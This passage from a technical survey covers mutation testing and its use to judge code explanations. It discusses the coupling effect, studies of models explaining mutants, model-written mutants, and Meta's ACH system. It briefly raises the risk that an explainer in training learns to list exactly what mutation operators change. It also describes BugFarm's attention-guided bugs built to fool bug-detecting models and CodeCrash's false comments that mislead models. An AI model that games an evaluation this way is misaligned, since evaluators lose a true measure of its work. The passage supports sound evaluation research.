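In practice Φ is far too large to check. The coupling effect is the observation that tests which catch simple errors often also catch much more complicated ones. If it holds, a tester can use a small set of single edits instead of all of Φ.

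Budd and colleagues proved a version of this for decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and the actions to take for each. Under certain restrictions, including that each rule has its own set of actions, inputs that kill every single-entry mutant also distinguish the table from every other table with the same conditions and actions. They also ran a "beat the system" experiment in which an expert who knew every error in 11 faulty Fortran programs tried to find inputs that killed the mutants without revealing the errors. The expert failed for 20 of the 25 errors, so any tests that killed the mutants would apparently have revealed those 20. Tests that exercised every branch would have caught only 8.

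Three of the five missed errors were omissions, such as a missing clause in a condition. The mutants exposed 13 of the 15 errors in existing code and 7 of the 10 omissions. These numbers are small, but Budd and colleagues expected omissions to be difficult to find, because finding one requires guessing at something that isn't in the program.

More recent evidence favours the coupling effect over a close resemblance between mutants and real bugs. Petrović and colleagues studied 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google. For 1,043 of them, or about 70%, they found at least one mutant that the tests missed while the bug was present but killed once developers had fixed the bug and updated the tests. A developer who had seen such a mutant earlier and written a test for it might well have caught the bug.

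The researchers then inspected 50 of the remaining 459 bugs. Stronger versions of Google's operators could have helped with 14, and additional operators, such as ones that swap names, with another 13. They couldn't think of a suitable operator for the other 23. Some of these bugs came from subtle changes to a program's configuration, and others from mistakes in a higher-level specification.

In a harder test, Stein and colleagues took the corrected versions of 397 Java bugs and searched for a chain of mutations that would recreate each faulty file exactly. PIT's default operators recreated 14 of 471 files. Five more flexible operators, including one that swaps names, raised that to 27. Most failures involved a method call or a conditional block that existed only in the faulty version. To add a call, an operator would have to choose a suitable one from all those available and put it in a suitable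 place, which is practically impossible with a general rule. Fixed operators can't produce the duplicate-removing version of `top_scores` for the same reason. It needs an added call to `set`.

Despite these results, Stein and colleagues think the competent programmer hypothesis is probably true. From the bugs they could partly recreate, they estimate that 60% need ten mutations or fewer. Whether a program ten edits from the correct one is "close to being correct" depends on how "close" is defined, and they say the field has not agreed on a definition.

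### From tests to explanations

The counterpart of the competent programmer hypothesis for explanations is that a wrong explanation describes a program close to the real one. This is sometimes true. For example, "Keeps scores above `floor`" describes the mutant with `>`, and any witness input for that mutant exposes the error. Fixed operators can therefore help check that an explanation is true of the original, as well as measure how much the explanation rules out.

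The counterpart fails when an explainer guesses from a misleading name. If the explainer described `top_scores` as returning an average, no single edit would produce the program it described. But almost any input would expose that mistake, so the checker wouldn't need a mutant.

The coupling effect carries over less well, because a test usually checks a whole output while a claim covers only one property of it. Consider this test:

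```python
assert top_scores([70, 90, 90, 70], 3, 70) == [90, 90, 70]
```

The test kills all four mutants in the table. It would also catch a version that removed duplicates, which would return `[90, 70]`, even though none of the four mutants involves duplicates. The explanation "returns up to `k` of the scores at or above `floor`, highest first" also rules out all four mutants, but it is still true of the version that removes duplicates. An explanation that fully specified the output would behave more like the test, but few explanations of real code are that complete. A perfect score on operator mutants is therefore weaker evidence for an explanation than for a test suite.

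Fixed operators are also applied regardless of how important the code is. If a function spends ten lines checking its arguments and one line doing its main work, most of the mutants will alter the argument checks. A good summary might cover those checks in four words and score badly as a result.

This problem is milder for test suites. Google's tool skips code such as logging statements, where a mutant would only prompt a pointless test, and developers can mark a mutant as "Not useful" to improve the rules for what to skip. Evaluators of explanations could collect the same kind of feedback from readers, but they would probably have to discard many more mutants. Otherwise an explainer in training could learn to list exactly the details that the operators change.

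### An early experiment with four operators

Li and Shin tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on operator mutants in a 2024 experiment they call Mutation-based Consistency Testing. They used HumanEval-X, a set of short programming exercises with correct solutions in Python, C++, Java, Go, JavaScript and Rust. They randomly chose 2,400 mutants, 100 per language from each of four operators: arithmetic swaps, comparison swaps, changes to literal values and statement deletions. The models had to answer `1` if a mutant completely matched the original description or `2` if it did not.

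| Operator | Mismatches noticed by GPT-3.5 | Mismatches noticed by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic swap | 38.7% | 90.3% |
| Literal change | 20.7% | 84.0% |
| Comparison swap | 25.7% or 30.0% | 81.5% |
| Statement deletion | 51.3% or 42.5% | 85.2% |

Two cells have two figures because the paper's summary by operator and its breakdown by language give different numbers. With either number, GPT-3.5 missed most of the mutants and GPT-4 detected most of them.

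Adding one worked example to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's average from 33% to 85%. Part of that gain may have come from the model becoming more likely to answer `2`, because the example was a mismatch and the scores cover only mutants.

The descriptions also made the task easier than judging ordinary prose, because many of them include sample inputs and outputs, which ordinary code comments often lack. If a description shows `add(2, 3)` giving `5`, a judge can reject a version that subtracts, even if the accompanying sentence is vague.

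### The Waterloo and Carnegie Mellon study

Khatib and colleagues had models explain original programs and mutated versions separately, then compared the explanations. They made the mutants by hand, following the traditional operator categories, so the study doesn't test an automatic tool. Statement mutants removed, repeated or reordered lines. Value mutants changed constants or parameters, and decision mutants changed arithmetic or logical operators.

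The first experiment used 12 Python programs, which the researchers wrote with GPT-4's help and edited by hand. They made 27 mutants of each program, 324 in all, divided equally among the three types and among the beginning, middle and end of the code. GPT-4 explained each version in a fresh session, given the prompt "Explain the following code snippet in plain English." Two of the researchers then judged whether they could identify each change from the two summaries, and they agreed on 96.6% of cases before discussing the rest.

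| Kind of program | Changes that GPT-4's summaries revealed |
|---|---|
| Single function | 76.5% |
| Single class | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes with multithreading | 17.3% |

In multithreaded code, several sequences of instructions run at the same time and can change the same data. The decline across the table is steep and statistically significant. But there were only three programs of each kind, so one unusual program could shift a whole row. Length is also hard to separate from complexity. The median program was 60 lines long where GPT-4 succeeded and 116 where it failed.

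Neither a mutant's type (p = 0.378) nor its position in the program (p = 0.890) had a statistically significant effect. Haroon and colleagues, by contrast, found that models localised faults much better near the start of a program. The result for type doesn't show that type is irrelevant, because in programs with several classes GPT-4's summaries revealed 48% of value changes but only 22% of decision changes and 15% of statement changes. Value changes lost that advantage in multithreaded code, which helps to explain why the overall effect was small.

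The second experiment used 50 human-written programs from Less Basic Python Problems, a collection designed to avoid overlap with models' training data. Each program had one mutant of each type, for a total of 150 mutants. Most of the programs were single functions, so this was a relatively easy setting. One researcher judged all the summaries.

| Type of mutant | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46.0% | 76.0% |
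| Decision | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| Value | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% |

No family of operators was consistently the hardest across the two studies. GPT-3.5 did worst on literal values in Li and Shin's experiment, but value changes were the easiest for both models here. GPT-4 had the most trouble with comparisons or decisions in both studies, while GPT-5.2 had the most trouble with statements. An evaluator who weighted the families by difficulty would have to redo the weights for each new explainer.

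GPT-4's summaries failed either by omitting the changed detail or by describing the original program instead of the mutant. In one case, the researchers deleted the line `j += 1` from a merge sort, and the summary still described the code as increasing the index. In another, they changed a hash map's load factor from `self.size / self.capacity` to `self.size * self.capacity`, and the summary still described it as "size divided by capacity".

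The study counts both omissions and descriptions based on guesses as misses. An omission also lowers a rejection rate, but a description based on a guess may not. Suppose GPT-4 explains a function called `get_min` from its name alone and says it returns the smallest element. The explanation is true of the original and false of a mutant that returns the last element, so it earns full credit. When the original program does what its name suggests, a rejection rate can't distinguish a careful reading from a correct guess, but asking for a new explanation of the mutant can.

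In more than 48% of the cases where GPT-5.2's summary revealed the change, it described the change as a mistake, using language such as "bug", "incorrect" or "will crash". Khatib and colleagues suggest that the model may succeed by noticing departures from familiar algorithms rather than by working out what the code does. If so, it might do worse on code that is unusual for a good reason, which is where a reader most needs an accurate explanation. These experiments can't show whether they are right, because many of the mutants were visibly broken versions of standard algorithms. Newer models have superseded both GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the scores are mainly useful as a baseline.

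## Mutants written by language models

A language model can write the call to `set` that fixed operators could not add to `top_scores`. It can also produce equivalent mutants or code that doesn't compile. Researchers therefore limit where the model may change the code, suggest what kind of change to make, and filter the mutants it returns.

### Filling in a masked fragment

Tip, Bell and Schäfer (2024), in *LLMorpheus*, kept the loop of a traditional mutation tool but let a model choose the replacements. Their JavaScript tool works in four steps:

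1. It parses the program and finds the conditions of `if` statements and loops, the parts of loop headers, and the receivers and arguments of function calls.
2. It replaces one of these fragments with the word "PLACEHOLDER" and puts the result in a prompt, along with the original fragment. The prompt includes up to 200 lines of surrounding code.
3. The prompt asks for three buggy replacements, each with a short explanation of how the behaviour would differ. It suggests changing operators or constants, or referring to different variables, properties or functions.
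4. The tool discards replacements that don't parse or that repeat the original or each other, then runs the project's tests on the rest.

The same method would work on `top_scores`. One fragment to mask is the list in the first line:

```python
kept = [s for s in PLACEHOLDER if s >= floor]
```

A model could fill the gap with `set(scores)`, which removes duplicates and makes claim 4 false. It could also change the arguments of `sort` to `key=str, reverse=True`, which sorts the scores as text. The function would then rank 90 above 100, because "9" comes after "1". The usual example input would not reveal this mutant, because it contains only two-digit scores. A witness input is `scores = [100, 90]`, `k = 1` and `floor = 0`, for which the original returns `[100]` and the mutant returns `[90]`.

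LLMorpheus produced this mutant in a real time-zone library:

```javascript
const num = Math.abs(input);     // original
const num = Math.round(input);   // mutant
```

The line belongs to a function that formats the hours and minutes of a time difference. Given −5, the original drops the minus sign and the mutant keeps it. StrykerJS, the fixed-operator tool in the study, has only 20 rules for changing function calls and can't make this change. Adding a rule for every pair of functions that could be swapped like this would produce far too many mutants.

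Tip and colleagues ran LLMorpheus on 13 JavaScript and TypeScript packages with CodeLlama, an open model from Meta. The model produced 9,967 suggestions, of which 29% were not valid code and just under 4% were repeats, leaving 6,712 mutants. They checked 517 surviving mutants by hand and found that 20% were equivalent to the original, compared with 1% of 430 survivors from StrykerJS. Many of the equivalent mutants looked like harmless tidying, such as passing an extra argument, which JavaScript ignores, or testing for a missing value in a different way.

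The results also depended on temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. For one package, 97% of the mutants appeared in all five runs at temperature 0, but only 17 of 4,200 did at temperature 1. An evaluator comparing two explanations should therefore generate the mutants once and use the same set for both.

Mutants also need a safe place to run. Tip and colleagues had to drop a file-handling library from their study because its mutants were corrupting files on their machine.

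### Rewriting the code that a model attends to least

In *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023), Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues wanted bugs that would fool models trained to find bugs. These models process code as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each token a numerical weight called attention. The researchers assumed that changing tokens with little attention would barely alter the model's internal representation of the code.

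The BugFarm tool averages the attention that a small code model gives to each token and selects the 10% of statements with the least. It then prompts a larger model, GPT-3.5 in the study, to introduce up to three bugs by changing only those statements. It runs the small model on each mutant and discards any in which the changed statements no longer rank among the least attended.

BugFarm's bugs were harder for models to detect and repair than those from an older tool called μBERT. One detector missed 58.5% of BugFarm's bugs and 41.7% of μBERT's. A repair model fixed 28% of BugFarm's bugs and 49% of μBERT's.

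However, a bug that is hard for a detector to find can still have an obvious effect. In the paper's main example, a Java method builds and returns a wrapper around a collection. BugFarm's version sets the wrapper to `null`, so the method always returns `null`. Almost any explanation of the original method would be false of this mutant.

The idea could still help test an explainer, since an explainer may also miss code that gets little attention. But BugFarm needs a model's internal weights, which are not available for closed models, and a small substitute model may miss different code.

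The study also shows how much work it takes to check surviving mutants by hand. Ibrahimzada and colleagues recruited 97 people to label 300 survivors from BugFarm and two other tools, with three people judging each one. The labelling took 290 hours, about an hour per mutant, and identified 143 genuine bugs.

### Imitating real bugs

In their comparison of mutation tools, Wang and colleagues also introduced their own prompt, LLMut. In it, they explain what a mutant is, give the model a whole Java method, mark the lines to change and ask for one mutant per line. They also include six pairs of correct and buggy code from QuixBugs, a collection of small programs with known bugs. In one pair, `while (!queue.isEmpty())` becomes `while (true)`, and in another, `bin_op.apply(b, a)` becomes `bin_op.apply(a, b)`.

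The models also produced changes outside these patterns. The researchers counted the kinds of syntax, such as a method call or a type conversion, that appeared in mutants but not in the original code. The six examples introduced one new kind, and the fixed-operator tool Major introduced two. LLMut introduced 49 with the open model DeepSeek-V3.

Some of the mutants relied on the meaning of names. In a chart-drawing library, a GPT model replaced one of two variables, `leftBlock` and `rightBlock`, with the other, a mistake a programmer could easily make. An operator that swaps names could make the same change, but it would also swap many variables that nobody would confuse.

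### A comparison on 851 real bugs

Wang and colleagues tested these methods on 851 Java bugs for which they had a corrected version and at least one test that reveals the bug. Of these, 605 came from Defects4J and 246 from ConDefects, a collection of programming-contest submissions. Each tool mutated the corrected version within three lines of the place where the bug had been. The researchers then used five main measures:

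- **Real bug detection** is the share of bugs for which a test that reveals the bug also kills at least one mutant.
- **Coupling** is the share of mutants that such a test kills, leaving out those that are duplicates or don't compile.
- **Compilability** is the share of all generated mutants that compile.
- **The duplicate rate** is the share of all generated mutants with the same text as the original or another mutant.
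- **The equivalent rate** is the share of the mutants left after removing duplicates and those that don't compile that behave like the original. The researchers estimated it by checking about 96 mutants per tool.

Detection and coupling can differ widely. Suppose a tool makes ten mutants for each of two bugs. If the test for each bug kills one of that bug's ten mutants, detection is 100% but coupling is 10%. If one test kills all ten of its bug's mutants and the other kills none, both measures are 50%.

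| Tool and model | Bugs detected | Coupled | Compile | Duplicates | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | 40.1% | 23.5% | 100% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Major | 66.9% | 38.9% | 97.6% | 0% | 2.1% |
| LLMorpheus, GPT-4o | 68.5% | 51.7% | 67.8% | 7.1% | 4.2% |
| LLMorpheus, DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 52.0% | 68.1% | 6.9% | 3.1% |
| LLMut, GPT-4o | 89.9% | 50.6% | 76.4% | 7.8% | 3.1% |
| LLMut, DeepSeek-V3 | 91.1% | 50.8% | 77.6% | 7.5% | 6.3% |

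LLMut detected far more bugs than either fixed-operator tool. But using a language model did not guarantee a better result. LLMorpheus detected only slightly more bugs than Major, and BugFarm detected fewer, at about 59% with either model. The paper's averages for groups of tools are less informative because they weight each tool by its number of mutants. PIT made 16 times as many mutants as Major, so the average for fixed operators mostly reflects PIT's low score.

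More of the model-written mutants were also wasted. Nearly a quarter of LLMut's did not compile, and in a sample of failed mutants from GPT models, the most common reason was a call to a method that doesn't exist. The table's rates of equivalent mutants are based on one to six such mutants per tool, too few to rank the tools. A separate sample of about 95 surviving mutants per tool shows a clearer difference, with 11 to 13 equivalent mutants each for LLMorpheus and LLMut, three for PIT and four for Major.

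When the researchers randomly cut every tool to 11,397 mutants, LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 still detected 89.2% of the bugs, compared with 68.8% for Major, so LLMut's lead doesn't come from making more mutants. Major's score rose after the cut, which should not happen when a tool loses mutants, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

Memorisation does not explain LLMut's higher detection rate either. The models may well have seen the Defects4J bugs in training, since those bugs date from 2019 or earlier, but the ConDefects bugs date from 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ends. LLMut with GPT-4o detected 208 of the 246 ConDefects bugs (85%), while Major detected 138 (56%).

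The examples of real bugs made almost no difference to detection. In a trial on some of the bugs, LLMut with GPT-4o detected 85.0% with the examples and 84.7% without them. With DeepSeek-V3, it detected slightly more without them. The models had presumably learned what bugs look like from their training data.

The biggest weakness of the comparison is that it gave every tool the location where the bug had been. Someone testing a new program, or an explanation of one, doesn't have that information. The models are also old. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024, and several generations of stronger models have replaced them, so the failure rates in particular may no longer apply.

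### Mutating whole methods

LLMut did much worse without the hint. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, gave it whole methods to mutate. With GPT-4o, its detection rate was 29.9% on Defects4J and 7.4% on ConDefects. These rates are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones because they were calculated over bug-revealing tests instead of bugs. The main problem was that the model stopped early. For the Defects4J bugs, the researchers requested 46,873 mutants and obtained 6,519.

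Their new method, SMART, makes three changes:

- **Smaller pieces.** It splits each method into chunks along its loops, conditions and error-handling blocks, then requests mutants for one chunk at a time.
- **Closer examples.** It searches 130,000 real Java bugs for the six whose code is most similar to the chunk, and puts those in the prompt instead of a fixed set.
- **Fine-tuning.** It trains the model further on 13,760 mutants that tests had already shown to be coupled with real bugs.

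In one case, the search found a bug in which a programmer had confused rows with columns. The model then changed `dataset.getRowCount()` to `dataset.getColumnCount()` in the target code. Writing this mutant, like swapping left and right, requires knowing which two things people mix up.

SMART detected 92.6% of the bugs and LLMut 57.9%, averaged over models and both datasets. SMART improved on LLMut mainly by producing more mutants, not by making each one more realistic. Splitting the code into smaller pieces and using closer examples, without fine-tuning, raised GPT-4o's detection rate on Defects4J from 29.9% to 89.4%, while the share of its mutants that were coupled with real bugs barely changed, from 37.9% to 37.2%. Splitting the code helped most, and closer examples added little once the code was split.

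This matters for long functions, where a single request may leave most of the code untouched. However, splitting them takes more tokens. SMART sends an average of 4.6 requests per method, each longer than LLMut's single request, so it uses about six times as many tokens per method. Fine-tuning can make a small model good enough, which reduces the price per token. A fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters detected about 94% of the bugs on both datasets.

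### Letting the model see the tests

None of these methods shows the model what the existing tests check. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, put the tests in the prompt and told the model to write mutants that pass them. They used two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, which average 7.7 and 3 tests per problem, respectively.

Their main prompt contains the problem statement, a correct solution and these basic tests. It requests one "subtle, realistic logic bug" under several conditions:

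- The mutant must keep the function's signature and pass every basic test.
- It must fail on some input that the problem statement allows.
- It must not rely on tricks such as arbitrary "magic numbers".

The model has to look for behavior the tests don't check, plan a small edit that changes that behavior, and work through each test to make sure the mutant would pass. A matching prompt leaves out the tests.

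Each model wrote one mutant per problem. To find out which mutants were real faults, the researchers used EvalPlus, which adds many more tests to the same problems. A mutant counted as a verified fault if it passed all the basic tests and failed at least one of the additional ones.

| Share of mutants that were verified faults | HumanEval, tests shown | HumanEval, tests hidden | MBPP, tests shown | MBPP, tests hidden |
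|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.8% | 12.2% | 79.1% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 81.1% | 11.6% | 73.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 20.7% | 72.5% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.5% | 17.1% | 57.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 31.7% | 5.5% | 38.9% | 9.5% |

For mutmut, a fixed-operator tool for Python, the figures were 4.4% and 5.7%. These percentages make mutmut look worse than it was, because it wrote many mutants for each problem. On HumanEval's 164 problems, it produced 126 verified faults, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 144 when it was shown the tests. Mutmut's disadvantage was that it needed 2,841 mutants to produce those 126 faults.

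Every model did better when shown the tests. Wang and colleagues, however, had found that adding tests to LLMut's prompt slightly reduced detection. Kiele and colleagues suggest that the results differ because LLMut's prompt included the tests as background, without an instruction to evade them. The studies also measured different things, since a mutant that evades the tests need not resemble any real bug.

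Much of the advantage of having the tests disappears if the model can try again. When the researchers ran each mutant and let Gemini 3.1 Pro try up to two more times with feedback, its success rate on HumanEval without the tests rose from 12.2% to 83.5%. With the tests, it reached 98.2%.

Seeing the tests helped the models find gaps in them, but it didn't make the verified faults subtler. Kiele and colleagues measured subtlety by the share of EvalPlus tests that a mutant failed, with a lower share meaning a subtler fault. The median share was roughly 10 to 30% with the tests shown, much the same as with the tests hidden or with mutmut.

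Including the tests in the prompt reduced the number of tokens used per verified fault for every model except GPT-4.1 Mini. The count covers all the tokens a model used, including its reasoning. Suppose a prompt with tests uses 3,000 tokens and succeeds 80% of the time, while one without them uses 1,000 and succeeds 12% of the time. The prompt with tests would use 3,750 tokens per verified fault, and the one without them about 8,300. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini also took less time per verified fault than mutmut, at 37 seconds against 54 on HumanEval, although mutmut was much faster per mutant.

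Some mutants passed even the EvalPlus tests. One researcher reviewed all 65 such mutants from Gemini 3.1 Pro and judged 49 to be real bugs, 7 to be ambiguous because the problem statement was unclear, and 9 to be equivalent. That is 9 of 542 mutants in total, which suggests that equivalent mutants may be a much smaller problem with recent models, at least on short exercises.

### Using these mutants on explanations

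These studies measured whether mutants help to improve tests, and none of them scored an explanation. A mutant that is poor for improving tests can still be good for testing an explanation.

Kiele and colleagues, for instance, counted a mutant as a failure if a basic test killed it, because it revealed no gap in the tests. For an explanation, such a mutant is valid. It runs, and the failed test supplies a witness input. Counting both these mutants and the verified faults changes the ranking on HumanEval:

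| Source of mutants | Killed by a basic test | Killed only by EvalPlus | Valid for testing an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests hidden | 143 | 20 | 163 of 164 (99%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests shown | 4 | 144 | 148 of 164 (90%) |
| mutmut | 1,473 | 126 | 1,599 of 2,841 (56%) |

The prompt that did badly at finding gaps in the tests produced a valid mutant for all but one problem. On MBPP, too, Gemini produced a higher share of valid mutants when the tests were hidden (92%) than when they were shown (80%).

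Mutants that tests don't detect may also be unfair to a good explanation. One HumanEval exercise asks how many times a substring occurs in a string, and neither set of tests includes an empty substring. Gemini wrote a mutant that behaves differently in that case. "Counts how often the substring occurs" is a reasonable summary of the function, but it doesn't clearly specify the result for an empty substring, so the mutant could lower its score.

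Coupling similarly shows only that a mutant fails some of the same tests as a real bug. It doesn't show whether a reader would expect an explanation to cover the changed behaviour, so it doesn't establish whether realistic mutants are better for testing explanations.

The prompts also don't specify which behaviour to change. Ten mutants of `top_scores` might all alter the comparison with `floor` and leave claim 5 untested because none alters the caller's list. LLMorpheus does have the model generate a description of how each mutant's behaviour differs from the original's. An evaluator could check these descriptions on a witness input, then use them to sort the mutants by claim. Researchers have also tried choosing the change in advance. Meta's ACH system aims mutants at a stated concern, and intent-based mutation starts by altering the program's description.

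## Meta's system for mutants aimed at a stated concern

Meta's ACH, short for Automated Compliance Hardener, starts from a written concern, for example that an app could show a message to the wrong people. A language model adds faults of that kind to existing code. ACH keeps the faults that existing tests miss and writes new tests to catch them. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* reports how ACH performed on privacy faults between late October and the end of December 2024.

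Fixed operators suit this job badly, according to Meta, because few of their generic changes resemble the faults that worry a privacy engineer.

### From a concern to a test

ACH works in five stages:

1. Someone supplies the concern as text. It can come from a regulation, a requirement or an engineer's worry. In the 2024 deployment, it came from privacy faults that developers had already found.
2. A model receives the concern, an example of a past fault, a class (a unit of code that groups related functions, called methods) and the tests for that class. The prompt asks for a new version of the class in which every method contains a typical bug that violates privacy in a similar way. The model has to mark the start and end of each bug with comments.
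3. ACH builds the new version and runs the existing tests. It continues only with a version that builds and passes them all.
4. ACH discards versions whose text is identical to the original. A model called the equivalence detector compares the others with the original. It answers yes if the two will always do the same thing. Otherwise it answers no and explains how their behaviour could differ.
5. A model receives both versions and writes extra tests that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant. ACH runs these tests and sends the ones that work to an engineer for review.

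Stages 2, 4 and 5 each used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, with one short prompt. Current models are much stronger, so the success rates are best read as a lower bound.

In the case of `top_scores`, the concern might be that functions change data which belongs to their caller. A model could then write this mutant:

```python
def top_scores(scores, k, floor):
    scores.sort(reverse=True)
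    kept = [s for s in scores if s >= floor]
    return kept[:k]
```

It makes claim 5 false without affecting the return values, so a test can catch it only by looking at the caller's list after the call:

```python
scores = [70, 90]
top_scores(scores, 1, 0)
assert scores == [70, 90]
```

### From 31,677 mutants to 571 tests

Meta ran ACH on Android code from seven platforms, including WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and on some code that they share.

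| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Classes | 10,795 |
| Mutants generated | 31,677 |
| Mutants that built and passed the existing tests | 9,095 |
| Mutants that the detector believed non-equivalent | 4,660 |
| New tests that killed a mutant | 571 |

Most of the losses came at the first check, where 71% of the mutants either failed to build or failed an existing test. ACH's prompt includes the tests but no instruction to write mutants that pass them. Kiele and colleagues included that instruction, and newer models followed it in a large majority of cases, though on short exercises rather than whole classes.

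The 9,095 survivors included 2,246 exact copies of the original. A model may well return a class unchanged if the class has nothing to do with privacy. The order of the checks makes this worse, because an exact copy always builds and passes the tests, while most real faults do not. Copies were about 7% of everything the model wrote but 25% of what survived. ACH also stops working on a class once it has a version that passes, so a copy can apparently end the search before the model has written a real fault. Comparing each version's text with the original before the other checks would avoid this.

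The detector classified another 1,016 survivors as equivalent and gave no answer for 1,173, which left 4,660. ACH's new tests killed 12% of these, or 15% of the roughly 3,900 that the researchers estimate were truly non-equivalent. The 12% figure ranged from 3% for wearable devices to 25% for WhatsApp. When ACH fails to kill a mutant, someone has to inspect it to tell whether it is equivalent or the model couldn't write a suitable test.

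### How well the tests matched the concern

The researchers first sent 30 tests through Meta's ordinary code review, and engineers accepted 27, four after small changes. In December 2024, WhatsApp and Messenger engineers reviewed another 191 tests and accepted 140, or 73%.

The engineers also rated 175 tests for relevance to privacy. They considered 15 definitely related and 48 possibly related (36% together), and 64 definitely unrelated. Many of the accepted tests therefore had little to do with privacy. Engineers tended to accept a test if it ran code that no other test ran or checked an awkward special case.

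Messenger engineers accepted 90 of 100 tests, but WhatsApp engineers accepted only 50 of 91, even though they rated slightly more of their tests as relevant. The researchers suspect that team culture explains the difference.

The 36% is a better guide than the 73% to how well ACH targets a stated concern, but it's rough because engineers rated the tests rather than the mutants, and some classes may have offered no opportunity for a privacy fault. The researchers also noticed mutants that were in the right general category but didn't resemble the past fault in the prompt. They know of no reliable way to measure how similar two faults are.

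Of the 571 tests, 277 ran only lines that existing tests already ran, so they added no line coverage. The test of the caller's list above would also add none, because any test that calls `top_scores` with ordinary arguments runs all three lines, even if it doesn't check what happened to `scores`. Similarly, an explanation might have a sentence about each line of the function without mentioning whether the caller's list changes.

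### The equivalence detector

To evaluate the detector, the researchers checked 381 surviving mutants from four platforms by hand, not counting exact copies, and found that 137 were equivalent.

If a failure to answer counts as a verdict of "equivalent", the detector gave that verdict 82 times and was right 65 times, for a precision of 0.79. Those 65 were less than half of the 137 equivalent mutants, for a recall of 0.47. The researchers then added two simple filters:

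| Method | Precision | Recall | Equivalent mutants missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0.79 | 0.47 | 72 |
| Detector, plus removal of exact copies | 0.90 | 0.69 | 72 |
| The same, after stripping added comments | 0.95 | 0.96 | 8 |

The second row looks better than the first only because it includes 96 exact copies, which a plain text comparison can find. The detector missed the same 72 mutants in both rows. Stripping comments did reduce the misses.

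It helped so much because 93 of the 381 mutants differed from the original code only by a comment describing a bug that wasn't there. One of these comments began "Introduce a bug by not checking if the user is inactivated". Such comments can easily mislead the detector into judging that the behaviour has changed. With the comments removed, these mutants are exact copies of the original, and ACH can discard them without using a model.

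Exact copies and comment-only mutants made up 189 of the 233 equivalent mutants in the evaluation, so text comparison alone could have removed about four-fifths of them. (The published counts behind the last row seem to contain a slip, because the total number of equivalent mutants drops from 233 to 191. Correcting it would barely change the precision or recall.)

The researchers attribute the detector's results more to the mutants than to the detector itself. Most mutants either clearly changed the code's behaviour or clearly didn't, and the person checking them had to think hard about only 10 of the 381. A detector would probably do worse on subtler mutants. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* that prompting a model, as ACH does, was less accurate than fine-tuning a code model for the task, although the models they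 prompted are now old.

In the hand check, the researchers also used a looser standard than an explanation test can use. They counted a mutant as non-equivalent if it changed the program's internal state, even if the change never reached an output. Suppose a mutant of `top_scores` goes through the scores backwards when it builds `kept`. The list is in a different order until the sort on the next line removes the difference. The researchers would count this mutant as non-equivalent, but it isn't valid for testing an explanation because it has no witness input.

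### Comments that give away the answer

Comments that mislead an equivalence detector can also spoil a test of an explainer. Suppose an evaluator asks for a fresh explanation of the mutant with `>`, and the mutant writer has marked its work as ACH's prompt requires:

```python
# MUTANT START
# Introduce a bug by dropping scores equal to floor
kept = [s for s in scores if s > floor]
# MUTANT END
```

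The explainer can describe the change correctly by copying the comment, which makes it look better than it is. Even without the second line, the markers show it where to look. If the code still contained `>=`, the same comment could make the explainer look worse than it is by leading it to report a change that never happened. The comments can also mislead a model that judges whether an explanation fits the mutant. Running tests or conditions on the mutant avoids this problem because Python ignores comments.

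Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, added false comments to short Python programs without changing what the programs did, then asked 17 language models to predict the output. Average accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 70B, the model in ACH, it fell by 11 points on one set of programs and 13 on the other. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are probably harder to mislead. But a truthful comment would still reveal the answer to any model that read it.

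Removing comments takes little effort. Lam and colleagues parsed each program into a syntax tree and turned the tree back into code, which drops comments and standardises the layout. In Python, this leaves docstrings (descriptions at the top of functions) in place, so an evaluator has to remove them separately. Clues can also survive in a variable name such as `buggy_kept` or in a printed message. In the same study, false messages in `print` statements did about as much harm as false comments.

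The evaluator also needs to remove comments from the original program, or the explainer could recognise the mutants by their missing comments. ACH strips only the comments that the mutant writer added. That is enough for detecting equivalence, but not for testing an explainer, because it may leave a comment that was true of the original and is false of the mutant, such as "keep scores at or above `floor`". Leaving such comments in is a useful way to test whether the explainer trusts comments over code, but an evaluator should measure that separately.

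### Tests for a change under review

ACH protects code against future faults. It treats the program's current behaviour as correct, so it cannot find a bug that is already there. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) calls its tests hardening tests, which pass today and should fail if someone later introduces a fault. A catching test fails on the code under review, ideally because that code contains a bug.

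In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes catching tests when a developer submits a change:

1. A model infers what the developer intended from the changed code and its title and summary.
2. It lists the risks, meaning the ways in which an attempt to do this could go wrong.
3. It writes a mutant of the old code for each risk.
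4. For each mutant, it writes a test that passes on the old code and should fail on the mutant.
5. The system runs these tests on the developer's actual change. A failure is a candidate catch.

Suppose a developer rewrites `top_scores` to make it faster. One risk is that the new version sorts the caller's list in place to avoid copying it. The mutant and test shown earlier could cover that risk. If the developer has made this mistake, the test fails on the new version. It would also fail if the new version emptied the caller's list, a mistake the model had not predicted.

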